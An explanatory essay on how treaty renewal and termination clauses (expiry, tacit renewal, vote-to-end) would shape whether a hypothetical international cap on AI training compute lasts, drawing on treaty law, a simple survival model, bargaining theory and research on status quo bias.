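# Treaty renewal and termination defaults, and how they could make temporary limits on AI permanent

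## Three ways a treaty can end or continue

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Most treaties close with technical articles, called final clauses, which cover matters such as how long the treaty lasts and how a party can leave. These clauses also set the *default*, which is what happens to the treaty if no party does anything. Governments often forbid something only until they understand it better, or until rivals can check on each other. Whether such a temporary limit ever ends can depend on the default. In *Duration and termination*, Aust warns negotiators not to leave the subject to the last days of the talks, because it raises sensitive policy questions as well as drafting ones.

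Suppose forty states, including the United States and China, cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. The cap takes effect on 1 January 2027, and every government tells its public that it will last five years. Lawyers could write those five years into the treaty in at least three ways, which lead to different outcomes if every government has stayed silent by the end of 31 December 2031.

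### One cap, three clauses

Under the *expiry design*, the agreement ends on a set date unless the parties agree to renew it:

> This Agreement shall remain in force until 31 December 2031, unless the Parties agree before that date to extend it.

If the states do nothing, this cap expires at midnight at the end of December 31. Humphrey Waldock, who drafted rules on treaties for the United Nations in 1963, noted that such a treaty ends only once the date has passed, so the cap covers the whole of the last day. On New Year's morning, a company in any of the forty states can start a larger training run, and its government can allow it without breaking any treaty. Many real treaties have similar clauses. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for drafters, reprints one from a 1986 agreement on olive oil, which was to run until the end of 1991 unless its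 council prolonged it.

Under the *tacit renewal design*, the agreement continues for further periods unless a party gives notice against it:

> This Agreement shall remain in force until 31 December 2031. It shall then continue for further periods of five years, except for any Party that has given notice of denunciation at least six months before the current period ends.

*Denunciation* is a party's formal notice that it ends a treaty, or its own part in one. Here silence carries the cap to the end of 2036 for all forty states. A government that first thinks about the matter in December 2031 is too late, because the *renewal window*, the period in which parties can renew, object or vote, closed on 30 June. The model is the Genocide Convention of 1948, which ran for ten years and then for successive periods of five. By 1966, according to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles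 on the Law of Treaties*, a short first term followed by automatic continuation had become more common than a plain end date. (The Commission is the UN body of jurists for which Waldock wrote.)

Under the *vote-to-end design*, the limit stays until a required majority, or all parties, vote to lift it:

> The cap shall apply from 1 January 2027. At any time after 31 December 2031 the Parties may lift it by a two-thirds majority. It shall apply until they do so.

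Under this clause, the treaty has no end date, and the parties must wait five years before they may vote to terminate it. The 2000 coffee agreement in the UN handbook has a similar provision, which allowed a two-thirds majority of its council to terminate the agreement at any time. But that agreement was also due to end in 2007, so a vote could only end it sooner. Without an end date, such a vote is the only way for the parties to end the treaty together unless they all agree.

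The three versions differ in who bears the *burden of acting*, the work and political risk of seeking an outcome other than the default. Under the expiry clause, supporters of the cap bear it, because they have to win a new agreement among forty governments. Under tacit renewal, each government that is unhappy with the cap has to send a notice and defend that decision. Under the vote-to-end clause, opponents need twenty-seven votes. The choice of clause therefore affects how likely the cap is to survive.

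The first two clauses look alike because both contain the same date, and a press release could call either one a five-year agreement. Waldock quotes the jurist E. Giraud, who thought the resemblance misleading because a self-renewing treaty continues indefinitely and its periods only regulate when a party may leave. Waldock agreed with him on the substance. The term "sunset clause" is also confusing because it is a popular name for an end date, but in investment treaties it means nearly the reverse, a clause that keeps protecting existing investments for some years after the treaty has ended (Letizia, 2022, *The EU Termination Agreement and Sunset Clauses*).

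In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos drew a random sample of agreements registered with the UN and found that the typical one has a finite term. The share was over 80 percent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. The UN handbook, however, reports that most treaties run indefinitely. The findings probably differ because the handbook deals with multilateral treaties, those with many parties, while random samples from the UN register are mostly bilateral, as Helfer (2012) points out about an earlier sample in *Terminating Treaties*. A worldwide cap on AI training would have many parties, so it would be normal for it to have no end date.

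### Who can change the default, and for whom

The voting rule determines who can change the default. The sample expiry clause requires the parties to agree on an extension, which in practice lets one objector end the cap. The coffee agreement also had an end date, but its council could extend it by a two-thirds majority, so a lone objector could not have stopped the extension. When ending a limit takes a vote, a two-thirds rule lets a large coalition end it, while a unanimity rule lets any one party keep it in place.

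*Withdrawal* means that one party leaves a treaty while it continues for the rest, and *termination* means that the treaty ends for all of them. If a treaty has only two parties, it ends when either one leaves. In a multilateral treaty, Helfer writes, the remaining parties normally stay bound to each other.

Real treaties combine these features in different ways. The entries below for the Genocide Convention and the Indus Waters Treaty follow Waldock, and those for the Mine Ban Convention follow the UN handbook. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the two governments extended it by five years under a clause in the treaty. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* records that New START also had a withdrawal clause, so either side could have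 left before the end date.

| Treaty | If nobody acts | Who can change that | If one party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START (2010) | It ends after ten years | Both parties together, for up to five more years | It ends for both |
| Genocide Convention (1948) | It continues for five more years | Each party for itself, six months before a period ends | It continues for the rest |
| Indus Waters Treaty (1960) | It continues | India and Pakistan together, by a new ratified treaty | No right to leave alone |
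| Mine Ban Convention (1997) | It continues | Each party for itself, on six months' notice | It continues for the rest |

The last column is awkward for a limit on AI. Waldock's predecessor as rapporteur, Gerald Fitzmaurice, described a class of "interdependent" obligations, in which each party's duty makes sense only if all the others perform theirs. His leading example was disarmament, and a cap on training also fits the description. If the United States left the imaginary cap, the other thirty-nine states would remain bound by a limit that no longer restrained one of the two largest developers.

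Unless drafters include a clause that sets a minimum number of parties, a treaty does not end just because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women has such a clause and lapses if fewer than six parties remain. There may be an exception for treaties that could not enter into force without a particular named state. Helfer cites a commentary by Mark Villiger, who assumes that the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, once in force, would terminate if one of the states whose ratification it requires withdrew. This is a scholar's inference, so drafters who want an AI treaty to end this way would do better to write that into the text.

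### What the law supplies

The background rules come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980. Under Article 54, a treaty can end or a party can leave either as the treaty provides or at any time by consent of all the parties (FCDO, 1980).

The second route allows any treaty to be ended. Waldock observed that a treaty can be "perpetual" only in a qualified sense, since its parties can always conclude another one. The Commission rejected the theory that only a second treaty can undo a first, and held that international law requires consent but lets the states concerned choose its form. It also held that every party must consent unless the treaty provides otherwise, because ending a treaty takes away every party's rights under it. Twenty-seven of the forty states can lift the imaginary cap only because the text gives them that power.

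Article 56 deals with treaties that have no clause on ending or leaving. A party to such a treaty has no right to withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the party must give twelve months' notice. The Commission chose a long period to protect the other parties.

Helfer describes the article as an uneasy compromise. Fitzmaurice had presumed that these treaties bind until all parties agree to end them, with exceptions for alliances and commercial treaties. Waldock's draft instead listed treaties that states could leave on a year's notice, such as those on trade, alliances or technical and scientific cooperation, and treaties that bound them indefinitely, such as those on boundaries, peace or disarmament. The Commission replaced the lists with a single test, the parties' intention, and the final text added the nature of the treaty as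 a second ground. The compromise leaves unclear whether a state could withdraw from an AI cap with no exit clause. One government could call the cap disarmament, which no state may leave unilaterally, and another could call it scientific cooperation, which has a better claim to an implied right of exit. The Institute of International Law, a learned society, recommended in 1967 that states write any right of withdrawal, and its conditions, into the treaty.

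In Waldock's view, parties to a treaty with a fixed term and no exit clause have implicitly given up the right to leave before the term ends, even if it is long. A five-year cap with no exit clause would therefore be harder to leave during those five years than many treaties of unlimited duration.

The Convention lets states end or leave a treaty in exceptional circumstances, but the conditions are narrow. A state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Rapid progress in AI would probably not meet the first condition, since the parties would have adopted the cap because they expected such progress. A serious breach by one party can also release others, and a special rule covers treaties, such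 as disarmament treaties, where one party's breach radically changes every other party's position. But a lawful withdrawal is not a breach, so the thirty-nine remaining states in the example would have to agree among themselves to end the cap or use their own exit clauses.

### Unlimited duration and extraordinary events

Arms control treaties commonly combine unlimited duration with a right to withdraw. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is "of unlimited duration", according to the text reprinted in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament. The next sentence lets any party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The US Department of Justice (2009) quotes the same pairing from the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles.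 In these texts, "unlimited duration" means only that the treaty has no end date.

Later versions require somewhat more of a departing state. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, it must also notify the UN Security Council and specify which events it considers grounds for leaving. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has similar requirements and doubles the notice to six months, according to the US government analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*.

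Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) insist that this condition makes the right to withdraw a qualified one, since a party must first reach a particular decision about particular events. But the party makes that decision itself, and the clause names no court or council that has to approve it. The law review note *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* quotes a Professor Schwelb, who accepted that each state interprets the clause for itself but added that it must do so in good faith. Good faith alone seems unlikely to stop a determined government, particularly in AI, where a rival's suspected secret training run could pass for an extraordinary event.

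The waiting period is a firmer constraint. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, stresses that a state using an exit clause needs nobody's consent, but it acts publicly and remains bound by its obligations until the notice period ends. With three months' notice, a state that announced its departure from the cap on 1 January could lawfully exceed it in April.

### Permanent in practice

When a treaty is signed, no one can tell from any of these clauses whether its limit will last. A limit is *permanent in practice* if it still binds every critical party after several points at which it could have ended. A *critical party* is a state whose absence would make the limit pointless. The United States and China are both critical parties for a cap on AI training.

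Whether a treaty is legally permanent depends on its text. Waldock used "perpetual" only for treaties that run indefinitely and give no party a right to leave, and he thought them uncommon. Arms control treaties of unlimited duration usually do not qualify, because they allow parties to withdraw.

A treaty can be permanent in practice without being permanent on paper, and the reverse is also possible. Under the tacit renewal version of the cap, if neither Washington nor Beijing sends a notice in 2031, 2036 or 2041, the cap has become permanent in practice, although its text never bound them beyond the current five years. If the cap instead had unlimited duration and China withdrew in 2029, the treaty would remain in force indefinitely among the other thirty-nine states, but the cap would not have been permanent in practice.

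The definition doesn't set an exact number for "several", but one renewal is too few because it may show only that the original reasons for the limit still held. End dates, renewal windows and scheduled votes are easy to count as occasions. A treaty that any party may leave at any time has no such dates, so the evidence has to come from times when a critical party seriously considered leaving and stayed. A limit can also bind a state that is secretly breaking it, so permanence in practice does not guarantee compliance.

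## How the ending rule shifts the odds that a limit survives

The illustrative model below uses rough numbers to help show which differences between the three clauses matter most. Its inputs are guesses, and it does not come from a published study.

Suppose a limit has *k* critical parties, and at each renewal window each of them independently favours continuing with probability *p*. A government that dislikes the default may not act to change the outcome, because it may be distracted, divided or afraid of the blame. Let *f* be the probability that such a government acts, which falls as the burden of acting grows.

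- Under the expiry design, every critical party must both want the limit and act to renew it. The limit survives the window with probability (*pf*)ᵏ.
- Under tacit renewal, the limit survives unless some critical party opposes it and sends notice in time. Each party does so with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, so survival is (1 − (1 − *p*)*f*)ᵏ.
- Under the vote-to-end design, suppose that all the critical parties must agree to lift the limit. It ends only if every one of them opposes it and acts, so survival is 1 − ((1 − *p*)*f*)ᵏ.

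With two critical parties that each favour continuing 80 percent of the time, the formulas give these odds of survival:

| Design | One window, *f* = 1 | One window, *f* = 0.9 | Four windows, *f* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Tacit renewal | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Vote-to-end | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

If governments always act on their wishes, a limit is equally likely to survive under expiry or tacit renewal, because either clause lets one unwilling critical party end it. The odds differ only when governments might fail to act, since inaction ends a limit that expires but preserves one that renews itself. With a 10 percent chance of inaction, the self-renewing limit is almost three times as likely to survive four renewal windows.

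Under the vote-to-end clause, a party that wants the limit to continue can block its ending, whereas under the other two clauses a party that wants to stop can block its continuation. With these inputs, who holds this veto matters far more than the burden of acting. The veto still matters if each party is as likely to oppose the limit as to favour it. In that case, with *f* at 0.9, the vote-to-end limit lasts four windows about 40 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for each of the other two. A third critical party widens the gap because it adds another government that could block continuation under the other two clauses, or block the ending under vote-to-end.

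The model measures only whether a limit survives, so a cap on AI training would count as surviving even if the parties renewed it at ten times the old level.

### Votes among many parties

Many treaties let a majority decide. Suppose twenty parties vote on whether to end a limit, and each favours ending it with probability 0.5. A simple majority requires eleven votes, and the chance of reaching it is 41 percent. A three-quarters majority requires fifteen, and the chance is only 2 percent. Over four such votes, the limit has a 12 percent chance of surviving under a simple majority rule and a 92 percent chance under a three-quarters rule, even though the parties' opinions are the same.

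Whether the vote is to extend the limit or to end it matters as much as the number of votes required. If the treaty required fifteen votes to extend the limit, the limit would survive a window only 2 percent of the time.

The UN Security Council used this approach in 2015, when it lifted sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear deal. Normally, any of the Council's five permanent members could have vetoed a resolution to bring the sanctions back. Resolution 2231 instead provided for a vote on whether to "continue in effect the terminations" of the sanctions, so a veto would restore the sanctions. The Security Council Procedure website reports that some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto".

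### When the parties think alike

The model treats the parties' opinions as statistically independent, which is unrealistic. Washington and Beijing could both come to favor keeping a cap after a serious AI accident, or dropping it after a run of safe years.

If the two parties always agree, and favour continuing 80 percent of the time, all three designs give the limit the same 0.80 odds of surviving when governments always act, because a veto matters only when the parties disagree. With *f* at 1 and two critical parties, the advantage of the vote-to-end design equals the probability that they disagree, which is 0.32 in the original example. With *f* at 0.9 and perfect agreement, the odds of surviving one window are 0.65 under expiry, 0.80 under tacit renewal and 0.84 under vote-to-end. Most of the remaining difference comes from the burden of acting.

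Opinions also persist over time. Suppose each party forms a permanent opinion, independently of the other, while its chance of acting stays at 0.9 in every window. The odds of surviving four windows become 0.28, 0.64 and 0.96. The odds under expiry are still low because the limit ends if its supporters fail to renew it at any window. So the figures of 0.07 and 0.20 in the table are probably too low for a limit with steady supporters.

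### Leaving instead of voting

A right to withdraw can undo most of what a vote-to-end clause achieves. Suppose China wants to lift the cap and the United States does not. China loses the vote, gives notice and leaves, and the treaty loses a critical party. Japan did this when it left the International Whaling Commission.

If leaving is as easy as voting, the vote-to-end formula becomes the tacit renewal formula, and the odds that the limit survives one window fall from 0.97 to 0.67. Leaving is usually harder, because a government withdraws alone and in public. If an unhappy party that cannot end the limit by a vote leaves only 30 percent of the time, the limit's odds of surviving are about 0.87 for one window and 0.57 for four.

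A treaty's exit clause affects how hard it is to leave. Huikuri (2023) contrasts the International Monetary Fund, which a member may leave at any time, with the Paris Agreement on climate change, which no state could leave in its first three years. The Energy Charter Treaty continues to apply to existing investments for twenty years after a state withdraws. But if a treaty is very hard to leave, states may break it instead. Helfer argues that exit clauses and similar provisions let states adjust commitments that prove too burdensome rather than violate them, although overly generous provisions invite opportunism.

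Even a treaty with no exit clause depends on its critical parties' willingness to comply. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) model voting among sovereign governments that nobody can force to follow the result. A joint action in their model works only if every member takes part, which is also roughly true of a limit and its critical parties. In one of their examples, the action gives one member a net gain of 0.5 and the other a net loss of 0.2. Together they gain 0.3, so a rule that lets one supporter commit both would serve them well on average. But the reluctant member will go along only if it expects future cooperation to be worth more than the 0.2 it loses this time.

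In Maggi and Morelli's model, majority rule can work if governments care enough about the future; otherwise, unanimity is the best rule that members will obey. They also find that majority rule is easier to sustain when members tend to want the same things. This is awkward for the vote-to-end design, because it adds most to a limit's legal protection when the critical parties disagree, which is also when the losing side is most likely to walk out or cheat.

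### Renewal dates as leverage

Under the expiry design, a critical party can threaten the limit without wanting it to end. It can withhold its signature until the others offer something in return, perhaps a looser cap or a trade concession. Tacit renewal gives a party similar leverage if others believe it will send a notice. Under vote-to-end, a party that wants better terms has to threaten to leave.

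Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, defines the more powerful state in a bargaining standoff as the one that loses less while there is no deal. That state can hold out longer, so a renewal date favours whichever critical party would suffer least if the limit lapsed.

Deadlines sometimes produce agreement. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the US executive's authority to negotiate ran out. But in the later Uruguay Round, which Fearon also describes, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. The 1967 deadline was more credible because the US administration had not asked for more time. A treaty's expiry date probably also puts less pressure on the parties if everyone expects a last-minute extension.

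The prospect of renewal can also change what states do between negotiations. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, analyses this for climate agreements. A country that has already built wind and solar plants can cut emissions cheaply, so at the next negotiation it gets a smaller emission allowance than countries that invested less. Countries foresee this and invest too little. In the model, this can make a series of short agreements worse than no agreement. Longer terms reduce the problem, but they require governments to fix limits for decades without knowing what the right limit will be.

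For an AI cap, the equivalent investment might be in research that needs less computing power. A government whose companies had already adapted would lose little by renewing the cap, and its rivals would know that.

### Why states bargain harder over lasting deals

Even if a limit that is hard to end is more likely to survive, getting other states to sign it is difficult. Political scientists had generally argued that cooperation is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon accepts that a long future makes a deal easier to enforce but argues that it also makes one harder to agree on.

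His model has two stages. In the first, two states choose between two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has its own favourite and holds out for it until one of them concedes. In the second, each state repeatedly decides whether to keep to the deal. The longer the deal will last, the more each state gains from getting its favourite, and the more reason it has to hold out.

If the states don't settle at once, the expected delay is

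(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

Here *x* and *y* are the first state's yearly payoffs from its better and worse deals, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what the two states lose each year without a deal, and *r* is the rate at which they discount the future, which is low for patient states. In Fearon's example, compared with no deal, each state gains 5 a year from its worse deal and 6 a year from its better one. With a discount rate of 10 percent, the expected delay in the slowest equilibrium is one year, and the states have about a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year. Halving the discount rate doubles the expected delay to two years and cuts the chance of agreement within a year to 39 percent.

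A fixed end date has the opposite effect. When the gains from cooperation will last only a short time, parties have little reason to spend that time holding out.

The result depends on there being only two possible deals. Fearon concedes that when states can offer any compromise, bargaining theory gives no clear answer, although long standoffs remain possible. He also notes that in talks among many states, a government that holds out risks seeing the others sign without it. That risk should make most governments more flexible. But it would do little to hurry a critical party, since the others gain little from a limit that leaves it out.

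Some direct evidence supports the prediction. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) examined a random sample of agreements across several subjects and found that those without an end date had taken twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. States choose which agreements get an end date, so part of the gap may exist because those agreements covered subjects that were easier to settle anyway. A laboratory experiment in *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) offers similar evidence. It tested a model in which players divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes. The model predicted worse joint outcomes when further rounds were more likely, and the results supported it. Shifting strength is a realistic worry in AI, where a country's position can change within a year.

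### Today's agreement as tomorrow's default

Governments may also resist a limit they currently favour. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, study bargaining in which circumstances change and each agreement stays in force until the parties agree to replace it. A 2011 version of the paper uses public spending as its leading example. In a recession, conservatives may see the case for spending more but still vote against it, because they expect the other side to block cuts once the economy recovers.

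In the model, two players repeatedly choose between two policies, and a change requires both of them to agree. Each player gives up some benefit today to secure a better default for tomorrow. This makes disagreement more common, so the default lasts longer and each player has more reason to secure a favorable one. In one numerical example, both players prefer the same policy on average, though one only barely does. Their preferences conflict 34 percent of the time, but they vote against each other 77 percent of the time. The published version shows that bargaining can stop completely even between players with very similar preferences, if they are patient enough.

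Dziuda and Loeper name international treaties as one application. In a vote-to-end treaty, a government that would accept an AI cap this year must consider whether it could ever get the cap lifted. Expiry removes that worry because the default returns to no limit, whatever the parties decided last time. Tacit renewal mostly removes it too, since each party can leave by giving notice.

A demanding rule for ending a limit can deter voters from adopting the limit in the first place, as one of their examples shows. Three voters can adopt a policy by a simple majority but need unanimity to drop it, and the middle voter leans against the policy on average. If a simple majority could either adopt or drop the policy, it would be absent 69 percent of the time. The unanimity rule would reduce that to 55 percent if voters thought only about the present. When they look ahead, the policy is absent 99.96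 percent of the time, because the middle voter almost never risks adopting something so hard to undo. The exact figure depends on the inputs, but a demanding ending rule could plausibly also deter a doubtful government whose signature a treaty needs.

Dziuda and Loeper take their results as support for automatic sunsets, which are end dates that a rule attaches to every measure. Treaty negotiators rarely have such a rule, so they have to bargain over the end date. A government that wants a permanent limit has reason to oppose any end date.

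### Ease of signing and ease of lasting

The features that help a limit last therefore tend to make states less willing to sign it. The Security Council has the same problem, because the veto makes its resolutions hard to correct later, which can make members wary of letting them pass (Galbraith 2021). According to *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, states may also refuse to commit if they expect circumstances to change what they gain. An end date protects them against that risk, and the article's data show that states use end dates more often when uncertainty is high.

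In the survival model with its original inputs, a vote-to-end limit is 4.3 times as likely as a self-renewing one to last four windows, so it could be only a quarter as likely to be signed and still be slightly more likely to exist at the end. If the critical parties always agree with each other, though, a drop of about a sixth in the chance of signing cancels that advantage. The vote-to-end limit has no advantage at all when an exit is as easy to use as a vote.

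Some research suggests that long commitments can encourage countries to join a treaty. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, find that only large coalitions choose long agreements, which spare them the repeated bargaining that discourages investment. A country that stays out may leave the others with a short agreement and more bargaining, so it has a reason to join. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) show that this incentive disappears if countries have a clean technology that is cheap enough and quick to install. The argument depends on short agreements being harmful, and it is unclear whether they would be for AI.

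According to Nzelibe's *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, treaties are most exposed to collapse or withdrawal when governments negotiated them without conflict among domestic groups. If that holds for AI, a cap that passes easily because it does not yet constrain any company could be fragile under any of the three clauses.

A lapse also need not be final, although the survival model assumes it is. In *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, Karp and Sakamoto (2018) describe patient countries that understand cooperation is possible but difficult, and that reach an effective agreement after a series of short, ineffective ones. For a limit on AI, how much harm the lapses do depends on what developers do between agreements, since the next treaty cannot undo a training run that finishes during a lapse.

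## Evidence that states stick with the default

The survival model's value of 0.9 for *f*, the chance that a government unhappy with the default acts to change it, was a guess. The best evidence on the real figure comes from the many treaties that let a state choose, when it joins, whether to consent in advance to cases at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. The court can hear a case only if the governments involved consent. If they have consented in advance, one can later take another to court over the treaty without asking again.

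### One promise, two clauses

In *Treaty Options*, Galbraith (2013) compared opt-out and opt-in clauses on the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in multilateral treaties. Under an opt-out clause, a state that joins the treaty accepts the court's jurisdiction unless it declares otherwise. For example, a state signing or joining the 1984 Convention against Torture may declare that it "does not consider itself bound" by the paragraph about the court. Under an opt-in clause, a state that joins the treaty is not subject to the court's jurisdiction unless it files a further declaration. Under either clause, a government can depart from the default with a short declaration.

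*Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019) reports that, on Galbraith's averages, about 80 percent of parties accept the court when they must opt out to avoid it, and about 5 percent when they must opt in. When Hyvarinen summarized Galbraith's study in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, only the Netherlands had opted in under the UN climate convention. By Vermeer and Akande's own count, four of the 34 parties to a 1998 protocol on heavy-metal pollution had accepted the court. They also found that only three of the 181 parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention had accepted compulsory arbitration, in which a panel set up for the dispute makes a binding decision.

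The timing rules make the gap harder to explain, because a state can generally opt out only when it signs or joins but can opt in at any time. The states that never opted in had years to do so.

Galbraith concludes that the framing of these options strongly affects what states choose, in ways that fit behavioural economics and conflict with rational choice theory. If governments only weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the court, the wording should hardly matter. Those that wanted the court would file the declaration, and those that didn't would opt out, since either step is a small burden compared with the risk of a lawsuit. If 80 percent of states really want the court, far more than 5 percent should ask for it.

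The two averages also give a rough value for *f*. If the same governments, with the same wishes, faced both clauses, a fraction *f* of those that wanted the court would opt in and a fraction *f* of the rest would opt out. The two shares would then add up to *f*, so *f* is about 25 percent (5 plus 20). With *f* that low and the model's other inputs unchanged, an expiring limit would survive one renewal window 4 percent of the time and a self-renewing one 90 percent.

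But the two clauses appear in different kinds of treaty. Most opt-in clauses are in environmental agreements, which usually have their own compliance procedures. Pollution also tends to harm many countries a little, so no single one has much reason to sue. Many opt-out clauses are in treaties on terrorism, trafficking and other crimes. Vermeer and Akande suggest that states accept the court more readily in these treaties, which mostly target private actors who undermine governments. If 10 percent of parties wanted the court in the opt-in treaties and 60 percent in the opt-out treaties, the same averages would imply an *f* of one half. Hyvarinen reports that after Galbraith had considered other factors, the framing still seemed to matter more than the substance. Even so, the differences between the treaties probably make the 25 percent estimate too low.

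A third way to offer the choice is an optional protocol, a short separate treaty that states can join or ignore. The conventions on diplomatic relations (1961) and consular relations (1963) put the court's jurisdiction in such protocols. The court again has no jurisdiction by default, yet by 2019 the two protocols had 70 and 52 parties. Galbraith found the same pattern in human rights treaties, where states mostly joined optional protocols at much higher rates than they used opt-in clauses.

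So the default cannot explain everything. Hyvarinen mentions salience, the tendency to act on whatever has recently drawn one's attention. For example, people who fill in a survey about overdraft fees incur fewer of them in the following months. A separate protocol is probably harder to overlook than a paragraph near the end of a long treaty. Similarly, a government may be more likely to act if ministers must attend a renewal conference than if a notice period runs out.

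### Defaults among individuals and politicians

Psychologists and economists have studied the same tendency in individuals. They call it *status quo bias*, a preference for the existing state of affairs beyond what its merits explain. Samuelson and Zeckhauser described it in a 1988 paper, with examples that include following customary company policy, re-electing an incumbent and staying in the same job. Broude quotes their paper in *Behavioral International Law* (2015) and suggests that states may likewise refuse treaty reforms that would leave all of them better off, but he offers this as a hypothesis for others to test.

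*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results, each comparing opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, with 73,675 participants in all. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). When the choice was a simple yes or no, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points. This effect is large, but far smaller than the 75-point gap between the treaty clauses, which is another reason to suspect that subject matter accounts for some of that gap.

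The effect also varied widely. It was clearly positive in 46 of the 58 sets, statistically insignificant in ten, and negative in two, where the default reduced uptake. Around 98 percent of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Defaults worked better for consumer choices and worse for environmental ones. An average over such different settings is a poor guide to a new one, and none of these experiments studied foreign ministries making decisions about treaties.

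Averages like this can be too high if researchers publish striking results and leave weak ones unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this with a method that estimates which results are missing from a lopsided set. It estimated that eight were missing, and adding them raised the average to 0.80, whereas adding missing weak results would have lowered it. A second test found no significant lopsidedness, but they advise caution because that test is unreliable when results vary so much. The checks are therefore only mildly reassuring.

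The same analysis found that defaults are stronger when people see them as a recommendation or as the status quo. In an expiring treaty, the default is to end the status quo. By December 2031, the imaginary cap on AI training has been in force for five years and companies have built their plans around it, but it ends if nobody acts. A government attached to the status quo might work hard to extend it. Under the other two designs, the default preserves the status quo, so both tendencies keep the limit in place. The behavioural evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that self-renewing limits persist than for the claim that expiring ones lapse.

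Commitments with end dates can leave it unclear whether they are still in force. Under a 1992 European convention on conciliation and arbitration, six of the 34 parties accepted compulsory arbitration, all for fixed periods. By 2019 every period had run out, and Vermeer and Akande could not tell from the official website whether any of the six had renewed. No state had ever brought a case under the convention, so few governments had reason to notice that the periods had ended.

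In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than non-politicians to stick with options presented as the status quo, and to keep investing in a course of action they had already invested in. Both results suggest that leaders who had fought for a limit would be slow to abandon it. But the tasks tested individuals, and a treaty decision passes through ministries, cabinets and often parliaments.

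Van Aaken (2014) explains in *Behavioral International Law and Economics* that scholars who treat states as rational usually assume that individual errors cancel out within a large organization or never arise there. Random errors may well cancel out, but a shared preference for the status quo would not, because it pushes every official in the same direction. A change that needs approval from several offices can also stall at any of them.

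### Other reasons to do nothing

Governments can also stay with a default for reasons other than bias, such as the work involved in changing it. Filing a declaration takes little paperwork, but someone has to decide whether it is worth filing. Vermeer and Akande's sample contains 239 major multilateral treaties, and a small foreign ministry can't give each dispute clause much thought. This work is unlikely to be the full explanation, though. Broude cites research on contracts in which people preferred default terms even when the terms were very easy to change and keeping them brought no strategic advantage.

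Objecting also sends a signal. A government that opts out of the court when it joins a treaty against torture may look as if it expects an accusation, whereas no one is likely to notice if it fails to opt in. This difference in political risk would explain much of the gap between the clauses even if governments had no bias toward the default. Giving notice of withdrawal from a treaty attracts much more attention than entering a reservation to one of its paragraphs, so the risk is probably a stronger deterrent for a party that wants to end a limit.

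Domestic politics can have a similar effect. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which Vermeer and Akande call a major obstacle to accepting the court's jurisdiction. If extending a limit required a new treaty, 34 senators could let it lapse, but they could not end a limit that renewed automatically, because the renewal would not need the Senate's approval.

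Some inertia may be habit. Members of the World Trade Organization can make many decisions by majority vote, including some amendments to its treaties, but Broude notes that they rarely do and still work by consensus. Treaty drafters also often copy a standard dispute clause from one agreement to the next. A treaty's members might therefore never use a power to vote a limit away, even if they had the votes.

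Whichever of these explanations is right, *f* is lower and the survival formulas work the same way. But the explanations differ in what would make a government act. A reminder from the treaty's secretariat could overcome inattention but not a hostile Senate.

### When leaders are paying attention

A cap on AI training would affect national security and some of the world's largest companies, so presidents would know the renewal date and their advisers would have prepared for it. Defaults might matter least in this kind of case, because they work best on people who are busy with something else.

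The treaty record gives this objection considerable support. The 20 percent of parties that opt out of the court are often the same states each time. Vermeer and Akande list the United States, China, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia among those that almost always opt out. A Chinese foreign ministry official has said that China makes such reservations "without exception". Both critical parties have a settled view on this question and act on it, so for them *f* is close to one.

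The comparison of clauses also did not cover arms control. According to Vermeer and Akande, disarmament treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General never provide for the court's compulsory jurisdiction, even as an option, because their subject is too close to national security. The gap between 80 and 5 percent therefore comes entirely from fields where less is at stake.

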